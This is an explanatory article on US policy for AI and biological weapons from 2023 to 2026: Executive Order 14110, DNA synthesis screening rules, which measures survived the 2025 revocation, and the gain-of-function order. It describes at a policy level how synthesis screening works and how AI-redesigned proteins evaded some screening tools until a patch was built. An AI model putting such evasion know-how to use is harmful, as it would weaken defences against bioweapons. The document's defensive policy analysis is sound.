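# US AI biosecurity policy after the 2025 change of administration: what lasted, what lapsed and who kept influence

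## Federal policy on AI and biological weapons before January 2025

US policy on AI and biological weapons consists of federal orders, guidance documents and funding rules meant to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It began on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which included a set of biosecurity measures. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A note in the U.S. Code lists Executive Order 14148 as the order that revoked it.

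An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Parts of Biden's programme survived the cancellation of his order, and other parts returned under Trump in new documents, most recently a national policy on DNA screening dated 5 November 2026. This is largely because the measures grouped under the order had different legal bases.

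### Two worries about AI and biology

The policy responded to concerns about two kinds of AI model. General models, the sort that run chatbots, can explain laboratory methods, help to plan an experiment and suggest why it failed. A person who wanted a weapon but lacked a biologist's training might use one as a tutor. Biological design models are trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict how biological molecules behave, and can propose new ones. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in a commentary on the order that a malicious user might design a new toxin or pathogen, or alter a known dangerous sequence just enough that a supplier's checks no longer detect it. Roughly speaking, the worry is that chatbots could let more people attempt a weapon and that design models could extend what a skilled person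 can achieve.

In 2023, it was an open question how much either kind of model added to biological risk. CSET's analysts called AI's effect unclear and wanted the risk from chatbots judged against existing dangers. Long before chatbots, some scholars had argued that the true barrier is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that documents can't pass on. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) report that argument in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, but they lean towards caution because language models now seem able to lower the expertise barrier considerably.

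The evidence on design models came later and was more direct. Epstein and colleagues describe how a team with members from Microsoft and several DNA companies showed in October 2025 that AI could redesign proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The team also helped develop a software patch, and on a second attempt the screening flagged all but 3% of the malicious orders. The guess behind the executive order was therefore sound, though the companies could mostly fix the weakness.

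### Why the policy settled on ordered DNA

An AI model produces text or sequences, but someone still has to make the molecules to get an organism or a toxin. Researchers commonly send a sequence to a commercial supplier, which builds the DNA or RNA and ships it to them. For some viruses, this genetic material is enough to recreate the virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook published a demonstration with poliovirus, using its known sequence and commercially available DNA, with no live virus to start from.

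The suppliers are therefore a bottleneck between a design and a physical object. Checking orders there works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* argues for screening partly for this reason, since synthesis is the step that would give an AI-designed agent its physical form. Sceptics reply that there are many other ways to get a pathogen, and that buying short pieces of DNA is only the start of a complicated process. Both points are fair and limit what screening can achieve, but it is still worth doing.

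Synthesis screening checks both the sequence and the customer. Suppose a university biologist orders the gene for green fluorescent protein, a harmless jellyfish protein that laboratories use as a glowing marker. The gene is about 720 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) long. The supplier's software checks letters 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on, for a little over 500 overlapping windows. It compares each window with databases of known sequences, both as DNA and as the protein that the DNA would encode, and finds the closest match. Here the matches are to a jellyfish and ordinary laboratory material, so the software does not flag the sequence.

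The supplier also checks the biologist. It confirms the biologist's name and university and looks for warning signs. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists such signs for suppliers, including a home delivery address, payment in cash and a request to mislabel the package. The supplier finds none and ships the gene.

If one window had matched a regulated virus more closely than anything else, the Department of Health and Human Services would also have advised the supplier to verify that the customer had a legitimate use for the material (HHS 2023). A vaccine researcher at a known institute would normally pass this check. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the FBI.

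DNA synthesis companies screened orders voluntarily for about two decades. In December 2006 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended common screening standards and proposed that the government make research funding conditional on using suppliers that met them. The government adopted only the first idea. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) was voluntary, covered only double-stranded DNA and called for screening for 200-letter stretches from pathogens and toxins already under federal control. It was the first screening guidance published by any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Five large suppliers had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009 with their own screening protocol, and most of the industry later joined.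 On 13 October 2023, HHS replaced the 2010 guidance with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a web page of ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, the revision added RNA and single-stranded DNA, shortened the screening window to 50 letters, covered machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory, and extended screening to any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated organism.

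The revision of the HHS guidance originated in Trump's first term, when the White House science office opened a review in 2018 and HHS asked the public for comments in August 2020. HHS issued the finished guidance 17 days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the guidance never depended on the order.

Voluntary screening left gaps, though people disagree about how large they were. In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to supply disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, a regulated agent. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. According to Epstein and colleagues, the consortium replied that the sellers knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had screened them correctly. That objection has some merit for the customer check but less for the sequence check, which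 ought to flag such material whoever orders it.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) sets out its biosecurity measures in several sections, beginning with a definition. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, applicable in many contexts and containing at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The first example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such use.

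Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies that were developing these models, or intended to, report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their training plans, who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters), and how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, had written guidance for such tests, companies had to report any results they already had on a short list of dangers. The first danger listed was lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors.

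Commerce had to define which models the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to models trained primarily on biological sequence data if they used more than 10²³, a threshold a thousand times lower. The order also required reports on computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in under twelve days and the biological one in about seventeen minutes.

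Section 3(k) defines its models as trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, which hardly describes a design model trained only on genomes. The lower threshold closed that gap, because developers would have to report such a model once its training passed 10²³ operations. CSET's analysts concluded that biological models would get closer oversight than general-purpose ones.

Section 4.1 covered testing. It directed NIST to produce guidelines for red-teaming and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, naming biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples. Much of this work fell to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body inside NIST. The section also directed the Energy Department to build tools for judging whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, chemical or biological threat, and to develop guardrails against such threats.

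Section 4.4 contained the order's main provisions on biology, and its first half required two analyses. The Department of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then had to report to the President, identifying the types of model that posed a risk and recommending ways to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The Defense Department had to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, for a study limited to AI and biosecurity. The study was to cover generative models trained on biological data, ways AI could reduce biological risk, and the implications of training models on pathogen data that the government owns or pays for.

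The second half of section 4.4 dealt with DNA orders. It required the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, to write a screening framework for suppliers, and NIST to develop technical standards with industry. Every agency that funds life-science research was to require recipients of its funding to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, an idea the advisory board had proposed in 2006. Homeland Security was to design stress tests of suppliers' screening and report the results each year.

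The last two tasks complement each other because a funding condition gives suppliers a commercial reason to claim that they screen orders, and a stress test checks whether they do. Epstein and colleagues found that neither NIST's specifications nor Homeland Security's tests had appeared when Trump revoked the order. NIST did support work on ISO 20688-2, an international standard that a president cannot revoke. Published in 2024, it calls for suppliers to screen orders of double-stranded DNA as short as 50 base pairs and to identify their customers.

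Section 4.7 required a council of agency data officers to write guidelines for security reviews of government data. Before releasing a dataset to the public, agencies were to check whether it might help someone develop weapons, including by training an AI model on it.

Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 ordered a proposal for a national security memorandum on AI, covering military and intelligence uses and the threat from adversaries' AI. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. It gave AISI the lead in voluntary testing of new models before release for risks that included biological and chemical ones. It also called for classified evaluations of whether advanced models could make deliberate biological or chemical attacks easier. The memorandum was a separate presidential directive, so ending the order did not automatically end it, but a president could withdraw it just as easily.

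The measures had four kinds of basis, which determined how each could end. A task that existed only because the order assigned it would lose its basis when the order was revoked. A published agency document stays in place until the agency, or someone above it, withdraws it. A signed contract runs until the parties complete or end it, and a statute lasts until Congress changes it. The duty to report on AI models under Section 4.2 depended on the order, which instructed Commerce to use powers under the Defense Production Act. That Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, is still law, but it did not itself create the reporting duty.

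| Section | Measure | Deadline set by the order | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | NIST guidance on red-teaming and on testing for biological capability | 26 July 2024 | The order for the task; an agency document once NIST published |
| 4.1(b) | Energy Department testing tools | Plan by 26 July 2024 | The order, with the department's existing funds |
| 4.2 | Reports from developers above 10²⁶ or 10²³ operations | Duty in place by 28 January 2024 | The order, using powers under a statute |
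| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security report on AI and weapons | 27 April 2024 | The order alone |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | National Academies study | Contract by 27 February 2024 | A contract with the Defense Department |
| 4.4(b)(i) | Screening framework | 27 April 2024 | An OSTP document |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | NIST standards for screening | Work to begin by 27 April 2024 | The order alone until NIST published |
| 4.4(b)(iii) | Screening as a condition of research funding | 180 days after the framework | Terms of awards, under each agency's own statutes |
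| 4.4(b)(iv) | Stress tests of suppliers | 180 days after the framework | The order alone |
| 4.7 | Security reviews of federal data | Guidelines by 26 July 2024 | The order, applied to a data inventory that a statute requires |
| 4.8 | National security memorandum | Draft by 26 July 2024 | A separate presidential directive |

### The 2024 Framework

OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (the 2024 Framework) on 29 April 2024. Anyone who spent federal life-science money on synthetic DNA or RNA, or on a benchtop synthesizer (a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory), would have to buy from a company that followed the 2024 Framework. A company that ignored it would break no law but would lose those customers. Agencies could grant case-by-case exceptions for health or national security reasons after consulting OSTP and the FBI.

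The full text (OSTP, 2024) drew largely on the 2023 HHS guidance and defined suppliers broadly. It covered ordinary DNA companies, contract research organisations, university core facilities that make DNA for other researchers, and "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers run remotely through software. Suppliers also had to ensure that resellers followed the same rules.

There was a good argument for tying the rule to federal research funding. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, had pointed out that federal grantees and contractors make up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA, so a rule for them would push most suppliers to comply. But CSET's analysts noted that the condition would not affect a lone attacker who takes no federal money, and thought that universal screening would need legislation. The condition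 also did not cover all legitimate laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

To follow the 2024 Framework, a company had to screen orders for sequences of concern (DNA or RNA that screening must flag) and check the legitimacy of customers who ordered such sequences or bought a benchtop synthesizer. It also had to report suspect orders, keep records, protect its data, and declare its compliance either publicly or to both its customer and the funding agency.

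The attestation was the only proof that a company met the other five requirements. A draft form from the CDC, the federal public health agency, asks for contact details and a signature under a statement that the company complies "to the best of my knowledge". It requests no test results, and the CDC estimated that it would take 20 minutes to fill in. A company with careless screening could sign in good faith if it believed its software worked well. Companies had to renew the attestation by 1 January each year. Twist Bioscience (2024), a DNA supplier, issued a version signed by its chief executive and promised to tell federally funded customers within 72 hours if its status changed. OSTP wrote that it would continue to explore independent audits, and the stress tests from section 4.4(b)(iv) would have supplied some of the missing evidence.

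At the start, suppliers had to screen DNA and RNA orders of 200 letters or more, in windows of 200. The window was to shrink to 50 letters on 13 October 2026, three years after the HHS guidance. In 2006, for example, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. An order that short would escape screening under the 200-letter limit but not under the 50-letter one. Suppliers would also have had to look for short pieces, in one order or several, that a customer could join into something dangerous. Shorter windows make screening more expensive, because a short stretch is more likely to resemble a dangerous one by chance and an expert has to review each false alarm.

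The definition of "sequence of concern" was due to broaden on the same day. Initially, a sequence counted if its closest match was a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists, unless the same sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. From October 2026, a sequence would also count if scientists knew that it contributed to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it came from. OSTP used softer language for this part, saying that suppliers "should make efforts" to screen for the additional sequences. An interagency group would review the science beforehand, as no agreed database of them existed. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, who at first only had to vet their buyers, were to build sequence screening into the machines by that date.

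In September 2024 OSTP revised the text and narrowed the definition for regulated organisms, allowing suppliers to exempt sequences that matched a listed pathogen but posed no known risk. OSTP called this a clarification. Epstein and colleagues regard it as a real break from the HHS guidance of 2010 and 2023, which covered every sequence unique to a listed agent, harmful or harmless. Together with the plan for October 2026, the revision suggests a consistent aim of judging DNA more by what it does and less by where it comes from. OSTP also made clear that suppliers should check every customer's identity, even when an order raised no alarm.

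The 2024 Framework called for companies to keep screening records, including the reasons for accepting a flagged customer, for three years, which was shorter than industry practice. The 2010 guidance had recommended eight years, to match the period in which prosecutors can bring a biological weapons case, and the companies' consortium still requires its members to keep records for that long.

The order gave funding agencies 180 days from April 2024, until 26 October, to put the purchasing condition in place. The September revision added a grace period, so researchers had to comply from 26 April 2025, starting with new grant applications. Some practical questions remained open, such as whether a laboratory with mixed funding could use its private money at a supplier that did not screen. The Biden administration said the agencies had done their part, and the Center for Health Security found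 public documents from the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department showing that those two had. But the compliance date was 96 days after Biden left office, and the stricter rules on length and sequences of concern were not due until almost eighteen months after that.

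## What the January 2025 revocation ended and what it left in place

The revocation left it unclear whether federally funded researchers would ever have to buy from suppliers that screened. That depended on what happens to an agency's work after the executive order behind it is revoked.

### What revoking an executive order does

A valid executive order has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court ends it, according to the Congressional Research Service. After that, agencies no longer have to follow its instructions.

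Revocation does not by itself undo what agencies did while the order was in force. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes executive orders from guidance documents, which state an agency's policy but lack the force of law, and from agency rules, which go through a formal procedure. An agency can withdraw guidance fairly easily, but to repeal a finished rule it generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons.

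A revocation affects grants and contracts less directly, because both sides have agreed to the terms. Suppose a university has a federal grant that requires it to buy DNA from suppliers that screen. Revoking the executive order behind that requirement does not alter the grant, so the university would still break its terms by buying elsewhere. But the agency is no longer instructed to put the requirement in its next grant, and it may drop it. In *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that nobody would know the full impact on government contractors until agencies began to rescind the rules and policies that carried out the old orders.

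### The orders of 20 and 23 January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a list of 78 orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), formally Executive Order 14148, contains the list and gives no reason specific to AI. The Republican platform had called Biden's order "dangerous". According to FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work*, Republicans complained that it would hinder AI development, and some called the Biden administration's AI safety standards "woke", but neither complaint was about biological weapons.

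Executive Order 14148 also required the heads of two White House policy councils to review the work that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The national security adviser had 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

Revoking an executive order can have a narrow effect. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. On 17 March 2025 the White House notified Congress that Trump had revoked the 2023 order but that the emergency declared in 2015 remained in effect.

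Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It required the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify whatever might conflict with that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Where they could not do this immediately, they had to grant every available exemption until they did.

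The order named only two documents for revision, budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI. It did not mention biology or weapons. The biosecurity measures had a fair chance of passing the review, because a screening rule for DNA suppliers does little to obstruct American dominance in AI and national security was one of the policy's stated aims. But the order set no deadline for the review and did not require officials to publish the results, so outsiders mostly had to judge the outcome from what agencies did next.

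Measures could also lapse without anyone deciding to end them. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, when a president repeals an order, career officials normally stop new work, wind down anything the new leadership objects to, and resume normal operations only once the leadership has reaffirmed a programme. Trump had also frozen rulemaking on his first day, so agencies could not propose or finalise rules until his appointees had reviewed them.

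### The state of each provision in May 2025

ARI expected finished, free-standing projects to survive and thought guidelines, programmes and regulations were more vulnerable. The biosecurity measures broadly followed that pattern, with the 2024 Framework as the main exception.

| Measure in Executive Order 14110 | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| NIST guidance on red-teaming and biological testing, 4.1(a) | The task had ended. AISI continued under the Commerce Department's own authority |
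| Energy Department testing tools, 4.1(b) | The instruction had ended, though the department could continue by choice |
| Reports from AI developers, 4.2 | Ended. Commerce had only proposed a rule |
| Homeland Security report on AI and weapons, 4.4(a)(i) | A one-off task, due in April 2024, with no remaining duty to follow it up |
| National Academies study, 4.4(a)(ii) | Published in March 2025 |
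| Screening framework, 4.4(b)(i) | Still in place, with a replacement ordered on 5 May |
| NIST standards for screening, 4.4(b)(ii) | Unfinished. NIST was still working with industry |
| Screening as a condition of research funding, 4.4(b)(iii) | Start date of 26 April 2025 for new grant applications |
| Stress tests of suppliers, 4.4(b)(iv) | None had appeared before the revocation, which ended the instruction |
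| Security reviews of federal data, 4.7 | The instruction had ended. The data inventory required by statute remained |
| National security memorandum, 4.8 | In force but under review |

Losing the stress tests weakened the part of the screening programme that remained, because the funding condition now relied on suppliers' attestations alone.

NIST's work on standards depended less on the order. The agency had partnered with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers and companies in the field, to write standards and help suppliers comply. The Center for Health Security was still directing suppliers to that partnership in May 2025.

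### Why the 2024 Framework survived

The 2024 Framework was an OSTP document and the funding agencies imposed the purchasing condition, so neither needed the order to continue.

The Center for Health Security's guidance for suppliers and researchers did not say definitively whether the Framework had survived, but its evidence suggested that it had. The documents from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department referred to the Framework by name, and the ASPR website still carried the text in May 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14292 of 5 May then called for officials to revise or replace the Framework within 90 days, without rescinding it in the meantime. The order is the most persuasive evidence, since there would have been little sense in ordering the revision of a document that had already lapsed.

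Even so, a policy that remained formally in effect was not necessarily enforced. An agency can stop enforcing a funding term without announcing it, and a page left on a government website is weak evidence that the policy it describes is being enforced. Executive Order 14179 also left the Framework open to review, and because the order did not mention biology, it gave suppliers no assurance.

Researchers had only partial instructions before the start date, 26 April 2025, because agencies had until that day to publish their terms. In its document, the NIH, the largest public funder of medical research, alerted grantees that the condition was coming. The Center for Health Security warned that agencies might set different requirements for existing grants, so a laboratory with two federal funders could face two sets of rules. It did not expect clarity on purchases made for someone else until the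 start date or later.

In April 2025 the Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* still listed the Framework's requirement as due that month. For simplicity, the Center advised institutions with federal life-science funding to consider buying only from suppliers that had attested to the Framework, even for orders paid for with private money.

The condition's start date came nine days before Trump ordered a replacement. That left hardly any time for agencies to process applications under the condition, or for anyone to learn whether agencies would enforce it.

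### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) outlasted the order that commissioned it by more than sixteen months. Executive Order 14148 did not list it for revocation, but the 45-day review covered it. FedScoop asked the White House for its position on the memorandum in January 2025 and got no response. That month, ARI treated the memorandum as still in effect and noted that much of its guidance relied on AISI.

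On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the earlier memorandum and its "associated guidance". This ended the presidential instructions on testing AI models for biological and chemical risk.

The new memorandum has no clause on biology. It mainly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. The testing and evaluation methods it requires are meant to establish whether systems that the government uses are reliable and secure. It is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses AISI's successor, CAISI. A classified annex was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and could include instructions on biological risk.

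According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the old memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. None of the administration's stated objections concerned biological testing. The biological provisions seem to have ended because they were part of that memorandum. CAISI's testing continued on a separate basis.

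### The National Academies study

The National Academies study was protected by its contract and appeared in March 2025, about two months after the revocation. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the study's main findings on biological design models.

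The Academies found that the best tools of early 2025 could design fairly simple biological structures, such as individual molecules, but not a self-replicating pathogen, which is far more complex. The tools did not capture well enough how the parts of a biological system interact. The Academies thought the available data on viral sequences was unlikely to be enough to train a model that could design such a pathogen.

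A group of experts from universities, AI companies and research organisations had reached a similar view in December 2024. They named the lack of viral training data as a main obstacle and knew of no case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm.

CSIS accepts that these findings describe the tools of the time but considers them a poor guide to future ones. A biosecurity expert told CSIS that the emphasis on current limits gave too conservative a picture. Companies were already building datasets to train more capable design models, and the expert predicted substantial improvement within three to five years. This criticism is reasonable, because if a shortage of data is what limits the tools, the findings are reassuring only until that shortage ends.

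### The end of developer reports

The duty on AI developers to report to the government ended with Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

Commerce had tried to put the reporting duty on a firmer basis. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to establish the requirements, but the Biden administration never issued a final version, so it never became binding. Trump's freeze then paused it. A related proposal from January 2024 stalled in the same way. It would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models.

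ARI thought the reporting rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form. Some Republicans in Congress argued that the Defense Production Act was the wrong law for collecting the information. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because Commerce would have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it, but it might still have faced that legal objection in court.

The proposal does not seem to have become a final rule by December 2026, and later policy has taken a different direction. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI, which the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes as his administration's first action to directly address the national security implications of such models. The order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to work with the government and give it access to certain models. *Trump Signs Previously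 Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied against it. This resistance to a voluntary scheme suggests that a compulsory one had poor prospects.

Executive Order 14409 does not fill the gap for biology either. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A protein-design model that cannot break into computers would fall outside the scheme, however good it became at designing toxins. No publicly known federal rule has specifically covered biological design models since January 2025.

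### Arguments over the biological threshold

The lower reporting threshold, 10²³ training operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, also ended on 20 January 2025. It was appealing mainly because developers can estimate the computing power a model will need before training starts, so the government could learn of a powerful model without first having to show that it was dangerous. Computing power is also a common, if rough, indicator of how capable a model will be.

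There was also a case for mandatory reporting, because few developers of biological design models take precautions voluntarily. CSIS cites a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, which found that fewer than 3% of 370 biological models had any safeguards, such as safety evaluations, limits on access or the removal of dangerous training data. Many of the others were small and specialised and may not have needed safeguards. But a reporting requirement would at least have shown the government which large models had none, without stopping anyone from building a model.

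The National Academies' findings, however, suggest that computing power may be the wrong measure. If the main obstacle is a lack of viral data, a very large model trained on plant genomes could be less worrying than a smaller one trained on viruses that infect people. The computing threshold would have covered the plant model but might have missed the smaller viral one.

The Evo models illustrate another weakness. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced in February 2025, learned from more than 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, animals and plants. They had done the same with the first Evo model and published its weights. Within weeks, other scientists had further trained that model on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans, which showed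 that outsiders could put back what the developers had removed. Such fine-tuning often takes much less computing power than training a new large model, so a duty triggered by large training runs might not reveal it. Section 4.2 also placed its duty on companies, so it was not entirely clear whether models from universities and non-profits were covered.

Any fixed threshold would also have become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power behind leading design models grew about 21-fold a year from 2017 to 2021, then twofold or threefold a year. Even at the slower pace, developers whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold would cross it in roughly two to three years. Commerce would have had to keep raising the threshold or accept reports on increasingly ordinary research.

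These objections are stronger against the computing threshold than against required reporting itself. The Commerce Department had the power to redefine which models the requirement covered, and could have based the definition on training data as well as computing power. The revocation ended the requirement before the department had done so.

### What CSIS and others proposed instead

In a report written after the July 2025 AI Action Plan, CSIS recommended testing design models directly. It wanted CAISI to lead evaluations of the most advanced models, including non-commercial ones, with help from a federal task force on AI and national security and from partner institutes abroad. Testing measures what a model can do, so it would address the threshold's main weakness. It would need money and staff, but CSIS noted that the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of NIST and CAISI.

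The report also recommended stronger screening of DNA orders. Federal control lists contained 63 pathogens and toxins, or about 150 including export controls, and a design model might produce something harmful that resembled none of them. CSIS therefore wanted OSTP and other agencies to plan a standard screening system that used AI to assess what a sequence does, with closer scrutiny for riskier orders. This would help regardless of who had built the model or how much computing power it had used, but it would not affect whether a model was released.

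Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Fordham argued in August 2024 that biological models might not yet contribute much to new pandemic pathogens, but that the ingredients for highly concerning models might already exist or soon would. They wanted governance in place before such models were built. Several members of the team that developed Evo 2 also thought dangerous capabilities were likely to advance quickly, so the concern is harder to dismiss as one held only by outsiders.

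CSIS's plan for testing has a practical gap, because CAISI can't evaluate a model it doesn't know about, and since January 2025 no federal rule has required developers to tell the government that they are training one. The reporting duty would have helped to close that gap.

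## The May 2025 order on biological research and its screening clause

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave synthesis screening a new presidential mandate. The order came out of a long dispute over laboratory safety and the origin of COVID-19. AI does not appear in its text.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

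In this debate, gain-of-function research means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. Zimmer and Anthes (2025), who covered the order for *The New York Times*, cite researchers who altered bird flu viruses to learn which mutations might let the viruses spread among people. Supporters say such experiments help scientists to understand how pathogens evolve and to develop vaccines. Critics say an accident could start the kind of pandemic that the researchers hoped to prevent.

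Gerald Parker, a veterinarian who once commanded the Army's infectious disease laboratory, doubted that the work would help with vaccines. In *Statement for the Record* (2024), his testimony to a Senate committee, he argued that it would help only if a natural virus happened to evolve in the same way as the laboratory one.

In 2014, after several safety breaches at leading laboratories, the federal government paused funding for the most worrying experiments. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS set up a special review for such experiments. According to Parker, only three projects reached that review between 2017 and 2019.

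COVID-19 revived the argument. The NIH had paid, through the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the outbreak began. At a hearing of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards* (2023), the Republican chairman, Brad Wenstrup, said evidence for a laboratory leak was mounting but conceded that nobody may ever be certain. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), describes a laboratory accident as the likely cause. The origin is still in dispute, but the case for stricter oversight doesn't depend on it, as Parker also said in his testimony.

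The Biden administration had already tightened the rules on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. Earlier policies covered only 15 pathogens and toxins, but the policy OSTP issued in May 2024 covered all 68 on the government's main control list and most others in the two highest risk groups. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed his order.

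### Who pressed for the order

Robert Redfield, who ran the CDC in Trump's first term, was a prominent advocate of pausing risky biological research. In *President Trump Should Reinstate President Obama's Moratorium on Risky Biological Research* (February 2025), he and Moffit urged Trump to bring back the 2014 pause. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, had criticised such research for years and told WFAE (2025), a public radio station, that an accidental or deliberate release could cause a pandemic.

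Some Democrats also supported the cause. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, backed a bill to have a new federal board review funding for high-risk research. The bill later passed committee 11 to 2, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*.

Parker, the senior director for biosecurity at the National Security Council, appears to have been the main drafter. In April 2025 the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump's Broad Ban On Risky Gain-Of-Function Research Nears Completion* reported that he was steering the order and had shut out the NIH institute that funded much of the research. This account relied on one anonymous source, and Parker did not comment. CBS News reported that he had served under presidents of both parties and had recently led the federal biosecurity advisory board. Several outlets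 named him as head of the White House pandemic office, but a former leader of that office wrote in Think Global Health that Parker never took that post.

The April draft would reportedly have banned work that made any virulent, replicating pathogen more infectious or harmful, and officials were still discussing criminal penalties. The signed order was narrower. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2025) noted that it included no criminal penalties and left several agencies to work out the details.

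### The funding halt and the objections to it

Section 3 required OSTP to write guidance for agencies to immediately end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. This part was less new than it seemed, because guidance for the 2024 policy had already barred funding for research covered by that policy in China, Iran, Russia and four other countries. The bigger change was inside the United States, where agencies were to suspend funding for such research at least until OSTP replaced the 2024 policy.

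Two days later, the NIH stopped accepting applications for the research, told grantees to look for it in their current projects and withdrew its instructions on the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Institutions had already made plans to comply with that policy. On 18 June the NIH issued another notice, cited in a legal commentary by Elliott (2025), on terminating or suspending projects.

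Section 4(a) gave OSTP 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the dual-use policy. The new version was to include stronger independent oversight, audits and more public information. A new policy had appeared by early August 2026, about eleven months after the deadline (Infection Control Today, 2026).

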